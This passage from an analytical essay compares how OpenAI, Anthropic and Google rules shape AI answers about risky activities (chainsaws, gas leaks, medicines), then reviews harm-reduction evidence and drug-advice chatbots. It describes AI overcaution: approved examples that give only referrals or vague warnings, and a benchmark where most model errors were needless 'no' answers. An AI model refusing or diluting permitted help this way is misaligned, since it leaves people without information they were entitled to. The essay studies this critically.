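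Anthropic's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, includes an exercise of imagining 1,000 users. OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*, which it revises often. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced the document's guidance on refusals with safe completion, which Yuan and colleagues had introduced in August. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list principles for teenagers in December 2025 and a clarification in August 2026 of how to handle false or unsupported premises, the kind of mistake behind the bromide poisoning.

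On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values would help a beginner if the model applied them well. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

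The examples below come from the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October. The company may have removed them in the rewrite, but they show what it considered a good answer, which is hard to tell from a list of values.

### Rules for customers and rules for models

A *usage policy* sets out what customers may do with a model, and a company can close the account of someone who breaks it. A *model spec* describes how the model should behave. OpenAI says some breaches of its usage policies are hard to prevent by shaping the model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards.

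People easily confuse rules about how customers may use a model with rules about what the model itself may say. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. People on social media soon claimed that ChatGPT had stopped giving health advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was untrue and that the model's behaviour had not changed. A company that sold unchecked treatment plans written by ChatGPT would break the policy, but ChatGPT could still explain to a patient what her tablets do.

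Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 had a similar rule. Businesses that used Claude to give the public medical or legal guidance had to have a qualified professional review it first, and had to disclose that AI was involved. The policy exempted wellness advice, including advice on nutrition. That exemption is sensible for most nutrition questions, but users can mistake a dangerous question for an ordinary one about nutrition, as the man who ate sodium bromide did.

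Google's 2025 terms for developers barred them from using Gemini in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Its guidelines for the model's own answers in the Gemini app called for avoiding factual errors that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances. Accuracy is necessary, but beginners can still hurt themselves while following accurate instructions.

These rules did not clearly cover electrical work. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses omitted it. OpenAI's wording covered any advice that requires a licence, but Queensland requires a licence for doing electrical work rather than for advising on it.

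### Chainsaws, knives and gas leaks

In the section on risky situations in its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm and to avoid advice that could injure someone immediately if it were wrong. When a user asks about something that could injure or kill, the assistant should consider the level of risk and how much knowledge or skill the user needs to control it, which a filter for bad intent would not take into account.

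The worked examples are less impressive. In one, a user on a video call points to a chainsaw and asks how to use it. The approved answer assumes he is new to chainsaws, since the subject hasn't come up before, and recommends professional guidance. The assumption is sensible, but the answer contains nothing about chainsaws. The user doesn't learn that the saw can kick back, that he needs protective clothing, or even that he should leave it switched off until somebody has shown him how to use it.

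In the next example, a user shows how he is chopping vegetables and asks whether his technique is correct. The answer OpenAI approves says his grip looks loose and suggests a video on knife handling. This is better because it identifies the actual fault, although it doesn't explain how to hold the knife. OpenAI rejects an answer that only warns him he will hurt himself. It also rejects one that only recommends professional guidance, calling it a refusal to be helpful.

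That second rejected answer is, word for word, the recommendation OpenAI approves for the chainsaw. A chainsaw is far more dangerous than a kitchen knife, so it is reasonable to withhold more of the technique, but the added danger doesn't justify giving the user less safety information.

In the most worrying case, a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen and asks what to do first. In the approved answer, the assistant tells him he "might consider leaving the area immediately", adds that ventilation could help if it is safe, and suggests contacting the emergency services or his gas provider. It also mentions that it isn't a trained professional.

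The answer OpenAI rejects is worse than the one it approves. It tells the user to open the windows, unplug the stove and run to a neighbour's, and then to try the main valve in the basement. Unplugging an appliance can make a spark, and a basement is a bad place to be during a gas leak. But the approved answer is tentative about telling him to get out, which he clearly should do, and it doesn't warn him about flames or light switches. "Leave now, don't touch any switches, and call the gas emergency number from outside" would be shorter and safer.

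The answer is vague because OpenAI instructs the assistant not to be prescriptive about the solution and to keep to generic advice that is common knowledge. This makes some sense if the model might be wrong about the details. But advice about a gas leak should be as direct as the approved answer to another user in the same section, who is frightened of a stranger outside the house. That answer lists steps he "should take immediately", starting with a call to the emergency services.

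### When to interrupt

OpenAI also tells the assistant to interject if live video shows something that could imminently injure or kill the user. If the danger is unclear, the assistant should wait. In OpenAI's example, a user walks away from a lit stove and the assistant stays silent. When black smoke rises from the pan, it remarks that there seems to be a lot of smoke and asks the user to be careful.

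An assistant has good reason to wait before speaking. Users will soon mute one that comments on every unattended pan, and in the experiments on live guidance, the version that spoke most often was hardly ever right. But when it should speak depends on how much harm waiting could cause. A pot of soup can boil over without much harm, but hot oil can catch fire within minutes, so the assistant should speak sooner about oil, even if it is less sure.

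When the assistant does speak, it should tell the user what to do. "Please be careful" is the approved wording both for the smoking pan and for a man working under scaffolding that looks about to fall. The man under the scaffolding needs to be told to move away. The user with the pan has left the room and needs to be told to come back and turn off the heat and, urgently if the oil is alight, not to throw water on it.

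### Licensed advice

OpenAI wants the assistant to give information on legal, medical and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. The assistant should add a short disclaimer or recommend qualified help.

One example is a user who gets dizzy and can't see when he stands up quickly. The approved answer explains that this typically happens when blood pressure drops as a person stands, and lists dehydration, certain medicines and heart or nerve conditions as common causes. It suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. The rejected answer only tells him that his blood pressure is dropping when he stands. A user who gets the approved answer learns more and is less likely to stop looking for other causes.

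OpenAI also rejects an answer about buying shares that contains only a disclaimer and generalities. In the approved answer, the assistant still declines to say whether to buy, but it explains why most people do better with a broad index fund and offers to set out the case for and against. So the rule on licensed advice calls for more than telling users to ask a professional, and the chainsaw user would have been better off under it.

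The rule's weak point is the word "definitive". A complete schedule for stopping an epilepsy medicine, as in Bowen Wan's case, is clearly definitive. Suggesting a dose of Xanax to someone who feels sick should count too, even with a warning attached. But a model could describe what "some people" take without telling the user to do anything, and a frightened or intoxicated user would treat that as the same advice. It would be better to judge a response by what the user is likely to do after reading it.

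The dizziness example also shows that a single reply can leave out an important question. The assistant lists medicines as a possible cause but doesn't ask whether the user takes any, so if he started a blood pressure tablet on Monday, it could miss the most useful fact.

### Questions the assistant should not ask

If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume the best and help. The assistant must never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. In the approved answer, the assistant calculates the volume and adds a brief safety note. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant asks whether the user intends to build the bomb.

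There is a good argument for this rule. Someone who intended to build a bomb would deny it if asked, so asking mostly inconveniences honest people. But the argument doesn't apply to questions about competence, which a sincere user has little reason to answer falsely.

The rule mentions only intent, so questions about skill seem to be allowed. But OpenAI's note on the bomb example says the assistant shouldn't ask questions "to determine whether to refuse or comply". Read literally, that would stop an assistant from asking how a user plans to check a wire and then declining to go on if the reply is alarming. The assistant could still ask if it used the reply to choose what kind of help to give. For example, it could help someone who has no way of testing the wire make the room safe and find an electrician.

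### Anthropic's way of weighing harm

Askell and colleagues rely less on worked examples and more on factors that Claude should weigh. These include:

- how likely the harm is, given the plausible reasons for asking
- how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect
- how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available
- whether Claude would be giving step-by-step instructions or general information
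- whether Claude would contribute directly or only distantly
- whether the only people at risk are those who have consented
- signs of bad intent in the conversation

Skill affects how likely harm is, though the list doesn't name it. A householder replacing a plug is unlikely to cause harm, can easily find instructions elsewhere, and accepts most of the risk himself. An amateur who wants to test a clinic's server could harm many people who haven't consented, and Claude might be running the program itself. The factors point towards helping the householder and stopping the amateur, even though both mean well.

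If a legal activity would endanger only the person who chooses it, Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy, and generally to favour autonomy. They also warn against citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats and lecturing people, because they don't think an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

A person can choose a risk only if he knows about it. A man with toothache who decides to exceed the limit on the label has made a choice, though perhaps a bad one. But if a man is taking two cold remedies without knowing that they contain the same painkiller, respecting his autonomy means telling him before he takes another dose. With home electrical work, the person who chooses the risk is rarely the only one in danger, because a badly wired socket may later hurt a child or a tenant.

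### Which cautions people can switch off

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. In a conversation, nobody can override a *root* rule, and only OpenAI can change a *system* rule. Operators can change *developer* rules. Both operators and users can change *user* rules, though users must ask explicitly, and implicit cues in the context can override a *guideline*. Anthropic's rules are looser, and let operators adjust many of Claude's defaults if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Anthropic tells Claude to be more suspicious of requests to relax a caution than of requests to add one.

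| Caution | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to danger to life | Root rule, which nobody can switch off | Operators can't stop Claude from pointing to emergency services or giving basic safety information |
| Holding back on medical advice | Operators can change it, users can't | Operators can relax it, and Claude may give more latitude on maximum doses to a user who is evidently a doctor |
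| Suggesting outside help with personal struggles | Operators and users can change it | Users can ask Claude to stop, unless there are signs of risk |

An operator that runs a hospital's software can remove cautions that would only slow down pharmacists, but the change also applies to any receptionist who uses the same software.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite moved the rule that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root to user level, so a user can now waive it. He regrets the change, although he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Side effects such as a deleted draft in the user's own folder are the user's own business, but a user's permission shouldn't be enough when they affect strangers, such as the owners of the vacuum cleaners that Sammy Azdoufal's program reached. Other rules may still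 protect those strangers.

### Users who may be under 18

In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the assistant should not take part in dangerous activities, substance misuse or efforts to conceal harm. It should offer safer alternatives, step in early when a risk looks credible, and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

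Much of this would suit adults as well. Wan was 31 when, according to her parents' complaint, ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor that she planned to stop taking her medicine. With teenagers, the risk is that an assistant will read "don't take part" too broadly. A 16-year-old who has already swallowed something at a party needs to know which symptoms mean she should call an ambulance, and she may be more afraid of her parents than of the drug. The principles allow an assistant to tell her, because they put prevention and early intervention first.

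Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its Claude app, but Askell and colleagues accept that some will use it anyway or reach Claude through another company's product. Claude should give age-appropriate answers when there are signs that a user is a minor, but it shouldn't assume someone is a minor from weak evidence such as spelling mistakes or an interest in video games.

### One beginner and a borrowed chainsaw

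Suppose a man who has never used a chainsaw borrows one from his neighbour to cut up a tree that fell across his garden, and asks an AI assistant how to start.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the assistant would correctly treat the user as a beginner. If it copied the approved example, it would only refer him to a professional. He might hire one or look for a video instead.

Anthropic has no published example about chainsaws, so we can only infer its answer. The activity is legal, instructions come with every saw, and the danger is mostly to the user, all of which favour explaining the job. But the saw could cause severe, irreversible harm, such as a severed artery, which favours plain warnings and a strong recommendation to have an experienced person show him first. Claude should probably explain the protective gear and the main ways people get hurt, and tell him that branches on a fallen tree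 can be under tension and spring back when cut. If children are playing nearby, he has to deal with that before anything else.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app would require the answer to be accurate, but they said little about how much to tell a novice. None of the three companies' usage policies would settle this, since using a chainsaw in one's own garden doesn't usually require a licence.

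OpenAI's newest text may bring its answer closer to Anthropic's. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". The model can raise these points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. It would tell the man with the chainsaw about the tension in the branches, which he had overlooked, and then let him decide.

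### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines. They used the developers' own models as judges, since a company's model should at least satisfy that company's rules when its own model is the judge. They found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers.

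In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a newer audit from OpenAI itself, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts with the help of AI models to cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
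| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-4o, the model in both the Nelson and Wan lawsuits, did worst. Guo and Wolfe point out that some of the improvement is unsurprising because OpenAI changed the rules after training the older models. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, and a model may well interpret an ambiguous rule the same way when answering and when grading. The researchers checked the marking guides against human judgements of sample answers, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

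The audit is less informative about accidents. Its prompts are mostly simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they don't weight the prompts by importance, so breaking a rule about haiku counts as much as breaking one about medicines. They give no separate figure for licensed advice, and such a figure would mean little because there are fewer than three prompts per point on average. They also tested only text, so the audit leaves out the chainsaw, knife, smoking pan and scaffolding cases.

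Compliance is also only as good as the rule. A model that told someone smelling gas that he "might consider" leaving would pass.

### Too cautious and too permissive

The examples partly support the complaint that these rules are paternalistic. An adult who asks how to use a tool gets a referral, and someone with an emergency gets a reminder that the assistant isn't a professional. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees felt insulted by a similar response, when a chatbot told him to see a doctor. Disclaimers also protect the company, and OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Users can't easily tell which warnings are there for their benefit, so they may learn to skip them all.

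People who think the rules are too permissive can point out that many of them are defaults. Constantin notes that users and developers can still change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz adds that the new version's explanation of what root rules are for puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law. He thinks this is a bad change, though most of the key elements remain. The change seems unhelpful for preventing accidents, since a person can poison himself without breaking any law or exposing anybody's data.

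Both complaints can be fair, because they concern different parts of an answer. The assistant should have given a firmer instruction in the gas leak example and withheld one fact in Nelson's last conversation. If a company cut warnings everywhere to address the first complaint, or added them everywhere to address the second, it would make one of those answers worse.

Mowshowitz's criticism is more practical. He argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples have the same fault. One shows that "just pick it up and start cutting" is bad advice about a chainsaw, which is already obvious. A harder example would be a man who has used a chainsaw several times, owns the right clothing, and wants to fell a tree that leans towards his neighbour's fence. He knows enough to follow detailed instructions but perhaps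 not enough to see why this tree is different, and his neighbour shares the risk.

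## What public health has learned from making risky activities safer

Public health workers have spent four decades helping people who intend to keep doing something dangerous, and have measured what happened to those people afterwards. AI companies have been writing rules for assistants for only a few years, and mostly haven't measured what happens to the people the assistants help.

### How harm reduction began

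The best-known harm reduction service is the syringe programme, which gives sterile needles to people who inject drugs. *Harm reduction* (Rhodes and Hedrich, 2010), a collection from the EU's drugs agency, traces the first formal one to the Netherlands, where drug users' organisations began handing out clean equipment in 1984 to slow the spread of hepatitis B. HIV tests arrived a year later and showed that far more people who injected drugs had HIV than anyone had known. The rate was 51% in Edinburgh and 60% in Milan.

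American drug users were giving each other sterile syringes by 1983, according to SAMHSA's *Harm Reduction Framework* (2023), and they carried on after the federal government restricted funding in 1988. That year Britain's official drug advisers concluded that HIV threatened public health more than drug misuse did. They therefore ranked stopping needle sharing first among their aims and getting people off drugs altogether last.

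The minister, Tony Newton, told Parliament that the government agreed services should help people reduce the risks of drug use as "an intermediate goal" on the way to stopping (Hansard, 1988). But he declined to recommend more syringe exchanges because he thought the early findings from 15 pilot schemes were not yet enough evidence. By 2009, 31 European countries had syringe programmes.

Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, summarise the principles of harm reduction. Under these principles, practitioners accept that people take risks, treat them with respect, and deal with the most serious harms first. They also check that a measure does more good than harm, and start with goals that people can reach now. SAMHSA adds that abstinence is "neither required nor discouraged", so someone who wants to quit gets help with that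 too.

### What clean needles achieve

Most of the evidence on programmes that provide clean needles comes from observing who uses them and what happens to those people, because researchers can hardly assign people at random to go without clean needles. The US health agency SAMHSA associates the programmes with about 50% fewer new HIV and hepatitis C infections, and more than two-thirds fewer when people also get medicines for opioid dependence, such as methadone.

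In a study that followed drug users in Amsterdam, those who took full part in both the syringe and methadone programmes had 57% fewer new HIV infections and 64% fewer hepatitis C infections, according to Rhodes and Hedrich. Either service alone can have very little effect. The people who took full part may have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit.

The evidence is good for HIV and weaker for hepatitis C, which spreads more easily, including through shared spoons and filters. *The Cost-Effectiveness of HIV/STI Prevention in High-Income Countries with Concentrated Epidemic Settings* cites American research that found little effect on hepatitis C.

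### What naloxone achieves

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose by pushing the opioid off receptors in the brain, so that the person starts breathing again. It is well established that naloxone works on the person who receives it, but it is harder to know how many deaths a community prevents by handing it out widely.

Between 1996 and mid-2014, American organisations gave naloxone to 152,283 members of the public, according to SAMHSA. The organisations that kept count reported 26,463 reversed overdoses. Some of those people would have survived anyway, so this isn't the number of lives saved.

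SAMHSA also cites a reduction of up to 46% in opioid overdose deaths where programmes had trained more than 100 likely witnesses per 100,000 residents. That figure comes from Massachusetts, where Walley and colleagues compared 19 communities over several years as the programmes expanded. Communities that trained fewer people had a reduction of about 27%. This makes it more likely that the naloxone was responsible, though the communities may have differed in other ways.

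*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) found that state laws making naloxone easier to get were associated with 9–10% fewer opioid-related deaths. But states that acted before 2011 seemed to account for the reduction, so it is unclear whether later laws reduced deaths much.

### Whether protection makes people reckless

Risk compensation, which economists call *moral hazard*, is a serious objection to making risky activities safer. The R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* gives the example of drivers with all-wheel drive, who often take more risks in bad weather because they feel protected. Similarly, someone who knows that a friend has naloxone might take a larger dose or use drugs more often.

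The number of deaths is

deaths = number of uses × risk of death per use

If naloxone cuts the risk per use by 30%, people would have to use drugs about 43% more often to cancel the benefit (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). A smaller increase would cancel only part of it, so evidence that some people take more risks is not enough to show that naloxone fails.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, tried to measure the laws' overall effect. American states passed their laws at different times, so the economists could compare changes after a law passed with changes over the same period in states without one. They found more opioid-related emergency room visits and more opioid-related theft after the laws, and no measurable net fall in deaths.

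An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018), went further, reporting a 14% increase in opioid-related deaths in the Midwest and calling the results consistent with naloxone encouraging riskier behaviour. Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?* quotes Doleac and Mukherjee's explanation that each use had become less dangerous, but the number of uses had risen enough to offset this.

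A successful law could increase emergency visits without anyone taking more drugs, because a person revived with naloxone may go to the emergency room but a person who dies at home does not. The rise in theft is harder to explain that way. Many states also passed their laws while fentanyl, a very potent opioid, was spreading, so it is hard to separate the laws' effects from fentanyl's. And a law only permits people to get naloxone, whereas the Massachusetts researchers counted people who had been through a programme.

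In a working paper, Rees and colleagues also looked directly for riskier behaviour and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. That is reassuring about people who take pills, but the finding doesn't cover heroin or illegally made fentanyl.

Alexeev (2026) makes the most direct attack on the study in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, arguing that it has the wrong dates for the laws, uses Google search data whose origin nobody can verify, and draws invalid statistical inferences. Wrong dates would be especially damaging because the method depends on comparing the periods before and after each law.

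Syringe programmes have produced a similar dispute. *Are Syringe Exchange Programs Helpful or Harmful?* (Packham, 2019) found that new exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2% but increased opioid-related deaths and hospital admissions. A later version, *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022), found the largest effects in rural counties and in places that opened an exchange after fentanyl had arrived. *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments* (McKenna) disputes this account.

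It is still unclear how much the naloxone laws reduced deaths and how much changes in behaviour offset the benefit. I think some people probably take more risks, but the evidence that this cancels the benefit is weak. Even Doleac and Mukherjee conclude that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" and may need other measures alongside it.

### Test strips and what they miss

A fentanyl test strip shows whether a drug sample contains fentanyl, but not how much, and a small sample can miss fentanyl that is unevenly mixed. Most of the evidence is about behaviour, not deaths. In a survey of 125 people who injected drugs in North Carolina, Peiper and colleagues found that 81% had used strips before taking their drugs and 43% had changed how they used drugs. Those whose strip had detected fentanyl were much more likely to report a change.

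This evidence is encouraging but much weaker than the evidence for needles or naloxone. The survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, and changing how people use drugs doesn't necessarily prevent an overdose. In the same survey, 77% said the strips made them feel safer. That feeling is welcome when a positive result has led to caution, but it could be dangerous after a false negative.

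Baltimore had three mass overdoses in three months in 2025, one of which sent more than two dozen people to hospital, according to NPR's *Federal funds can't be used to give test strips to drug users* (2026). Laboratory tests found high levels of an unusual benzodiazepine in the street drugs. Fentanyl strips can't detect benzodiazepines and naloxone doesn't reverse their effects, so responders needed to know what was being sold in that neighbourhood that week.

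The American government has changed much of its policy on harm reduction. In July 2025, SAMHSA moved away from harm reduction but would still fund fentanyl test strips, according to NACo's *SAMHSA implements new harm reduction restrictions in updated guidance*. In April 2026, SAMHSA's *Dear Colleague letter* (2026) barred federal health money for syringes and for test strips intended for people using drugs, but still allowed it for naloxone. Less than two weeks later, the White House drug policy office published a strategy that explicitly supported test strips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urge Agency to Reverse Prohibition on Drug Test Strips*.

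*A Federal Policy Is Complicating How Organizations Battle the Opioid Crisis* (Maucione, 2026) reports that federal officials say the strips enable drug use, while supporters credit them with saving lives. Nobody has good enough data on the strips to settle that argument. The evidence on needles and HIV is much stronger than the April letter suggests.

### What an assistant can't hand over

Syringe programmes offer much more than advice. Brookings (2024) describes them as a way to reach other services and get support without stigma. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Syringe Distribution Programs Can Improve Public Health During the Opioid Overdose Crisis* (2021) notes that people who use drugs developed these programmes for one another, so staff often know the local supply and can notice when a regular visitor looks worse than the week before.

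An assistant can supply only information, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a clean needle prevents infection even if the person using it has never heard of hepatitis C. The Amsterdam findings suggest more caution, since even clean needles did much less on their own than with treatment. So none of the results above is an estimate of what good advice from a chatbot would achieve.

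AI assistants also serve a wider range of people than syringe programmes do. Someone who visits a syringe programme has almost certainly injected drugs already, so clean equipment is unlikely to start them injecting. An assistant may get questions from that person, but also from their worried sister, a student writing an essay and a 15-year-old wondering whether to try a drug at a party. An answer that makes the person who injects safer might make the 15-year-old think the danger is manageable. Studies of syringe programmes can't show how often that happens, because they didn't include people like the 15-year-old.

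The case for giving practical advice is strongest when the user has made it clear that the activity has begun or will go ahead anyway. When that isn't clear, the assistant can begin with the reasons not to start and still explain how to recognise an emergency, since anyone who asks may need to know.

### How accurately models answer people who use drugs

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote most of the questions from material on harm reduction websites, in the style of people who use drugs. Three-quarters of all the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. The rest asked for a quantity, a time, or the risk of combining two substances.

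On the yes-or-no questions, ten of the models matched the reference answers 82% to 89% of the time. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, matched only 59% because it answered "no" to almost every question. Most errors were overly cautious. GPT-4.1's "yes" answers, which generally meant that something was safe, matched the reference 96% of the time, but it answered "no" to 22% of the questions where the reference answer was "yes".

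The models were much worse at quantities. They were often right less than 60% of the time, even when near misses counted as correct. Gemma-3-27B gave a usable answer to only a third of these questions and mostly returned blanks, which can't mislead anyone about an amount.

When the models could consult passages from the harm reduction websites before answering, the best score on the yes-or-no questions rose to 95%, and most models improved. But Qwen-3-32B, which had answered 96% of those questions in the required form, now did so for fewer than half.

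The most alarming mistake concerned mixing opioids with ketamine, which the reference classed as "dangerous" because a person can vomit while unconscious and choke. OpenAI's o4-mini rated the risk as low "under careful medical supervision". That may be true in an operating theatre, where somebody is watching the patient's breathing, but the person asking is probably at home without that supervision. When given the websites' material, the models stopped making such severe underestimates, though they slightly underestimated the risk in more cases.

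These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. The reference answers are also imperfect. In one example, Wang and colleagues criticise a model for naming a ketamine amount a third above the reference, but the reference gave only a minimum, so the model's answer didn't strictly contradict it. The bigger limitation is that the models had to answer immediately, so they could not earn credit for asking what else the person had taken.

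### A chatbot built for one job

Drugbot is a chatbot from Cranstoun, a British harm reduction charity, and Substancy, a digital health company. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes how they built it. In 2023 they developed the first version with harm reduction professionals and let only professionals use it. That December they released a public version that let users send anonymous feedback, and they later added a tool for finding local services because users asked for one.

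Drugbot won't discuss buying or making drugs, and it doesn't independently recommend medicines or guide people through withdrawal. If it detects signs of an overdose risk, a wound or someone injecting for the first time, it directs the user to human help. Paige Hoe of Cranstoun calls Drugbot "the doorway, not the destination". Referring people who are about to inject for the first time is sensible because they can still change their minds.

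The developers of a narrow service also know roughly who is using it, and they can check its answers on a few hundred likely topics more thoroughly than anyone can check a general assistant. But the service helps only people who have heard of it. Sam Nelson was already using ChatGPT for his homework and computer problems when he had a question about drugs.

Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told Filter that AI in this field needs human supervision and that people who use drugs should be involved at every stage. Brenda Curtis, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, worries about answers that sound compassionate and expert but contain a serious error. In a 2024 study, she and her colleagues studied AI answers to questions from online recovery forums. Clinicians often rated the answers highly, but some endorsed withdrawing at home when withdrawal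 required medical supervision, or gave the wrong helpline. There appear to be no published figures on whether Drugbot's users have fewer overdoses or contact services more often.

### Safer than what?

Harm reduction depends on comparing risks correctly. A smoker who switches to vaping still inhales harmful chemicals, but in much smaller amounts, because most of the damage from cigarettes comes from burning tobacco. If an assistant tells him only that vaping isn't safe, he may decide he might as well keep smoking.

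In an informal test in 2026, one person asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions about nicotine. All four correctly said that vaping is safer than smoking. But by the tester's scoring, 28 of the 40 answers contained at least one factual error, and 35 framed the evidence at least slightly misleadingly, usually by making the safer product sound worse than it is. One answer endorsed the myth that vaping causes "popcorn lung", a rare lung disease.

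The tester asked each question once, scored the answers without a second scorer and is not a tobacco researcher, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Some of the criticised caveats also seem reasonable to me. Every answer about nicotine pouches said roughly that they were safer than cigarettes but not safe, which is true.

Whether that caveat helps depends on who reads it. Suppose, with invented figures, that smoking seriously harms 40 people in every 100, vaping harms 4, and using neither harms nobody. If an answer persuaded 100 smokers to switch to vaping, 36 fewer of them would be harmed. It would still do more good than harm if it also persuaded 800 non-smokers to start vaping, since 32 of them would be harmed, but not if it persuaded 1,000, since 40 would be.

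An assistant can say in two sentences that vaping is much less harmful than smoking and that people who do neither shouldn't start. If a user says he has smoked for 20 years and can't quit, the assistant should begin with the first point and spend most of the answer on switching to vaping and other ways to stop smoking.

### Five principles for advice about drugs

Legal scholars have drawn on harm reduction to propose five principles for AI systems that answer questions about drugs:

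- Refuse narrowly. Decline to help someone increase a dose or combine drugs that are known to be dangerous together, but don't refuse the whole subject.
- Give accurate information about interactions, signs of overdose and safer use, based on reliable sources.
- Warn without judging, and tell the user where to get help.
- Keep only the data needed for immediate safety.
- Be open about uncertainty and about being an AI system.

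The first three would have changed Nelson's last conversation. The fourth is harder to apply. People often ask a chatbot about drugs because they don't want a record, and they may stop asking if they think there is one. But an assistant that forgot everything would forget that a user had recently reported an overdose. It would make sense to let users keep such a warning and delete the rest, and never to use the warning for advertising.

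The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* similarly proposes that developers train models to separate questions that seek safety, such as how to test a drug for fentanyl, from questions that seek help with a crime, such as how to manufacture methamphetamine. Those examples are easy to tell apart, but "How much is too much?" is harder to classify because a person can use the answer as a warning or as a target. The same article reports that the share of AI answers with medical disclaimers fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. This drop matters less if models now give specific warnings instead.

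One objection to all five principles is that a chatbot lacks clinical judgment, which depends partly on seeing and hearing the patient. The scholars reply that an assistant doesn't have to be as good as a doctor, only better than what the user would otherwise rely on, such as an online forum. An assistant can also check a long list of interactions in seconds and treat everyone with the same courtesy, which people who use drugs can't count on in a clinic.

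I find this reply convincing for general facts, such as which drugs slow breathing or what an overdose looks like, but much less so for deciding one person's next dose. The missing observations matter most for that decision, and a forum isn't the only alternative, since an American user can reach a free poison line at any hour. The reply also rests on the assumption that people who ask have already decided to take the drug, which may not have been true of Nelson.

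### Carrying the method into other fields

In amateur chemistry, accurate information and a respectful tone suit almost everyone, but there is usually little reason to make the activity itself safer. Someone who mixes two cleaners wants a clean toilet, and can get one without producing toxic gas. The man who ate bromide wanted to be healthier. Neither needed to do the dangerous thing, so the assistant can tell them not to do it and suggest something that serves the same purpose, rather than look for a less harmful way to eat bromide.

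Some home hobbyists are like drug users in that the risk of high-energy experiments is part of the appeal. An assistant can suggest a supervised class or a commercial kit, but if the experiment could injure a neighbour, it should still refuse to help with the dangerous part.

Electrical work suits harm reduction better. Many people will replace a light fitting whatever anyone tells them, and some can't afford an electrician. An assistant can usefully rank the goals in order: keeping the circuit off, not touching anything the user can't identify, having somebody test the result, and hiring a professional for the whole job if possible. A proper voltage tester reduces some of the risk to an amateur, as a clean needle does for a person who injects drugs, but the assistant can only recommend that the user get one. Having a tester may also lead the user to take more risks, so the advice should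 include what it doesn't detect, such as a loose connection that will overheat months later.

The principle of accepting a person's choice applies less well to electrical work, because later occupants live with the wiring. It applies least well to security testing, because the risk falls mainly on people who haven't accepted it.

That doesn't rule out harm reduction in security, since syringe programmes were partly meant to protect other people. In 1988 the British minister mentioned the sexual partners and babies of people with HIV. Handing out needles made those partners and babies safer even though the drug use continued. Giving an unauthorised tester a better tool would usually put other people in more danger, so an assistant should refuse.

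It can still tell him, without scolding, to stop and report what he found, or direct him to a practice site if he hasn't started.

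## Whether users understand the answer and act on it safely

A user can get correct advice and still have an accident. Telling someone to stop helps only if they read that part of the answer, believe it and stop.

### From a correct answer to a safe act

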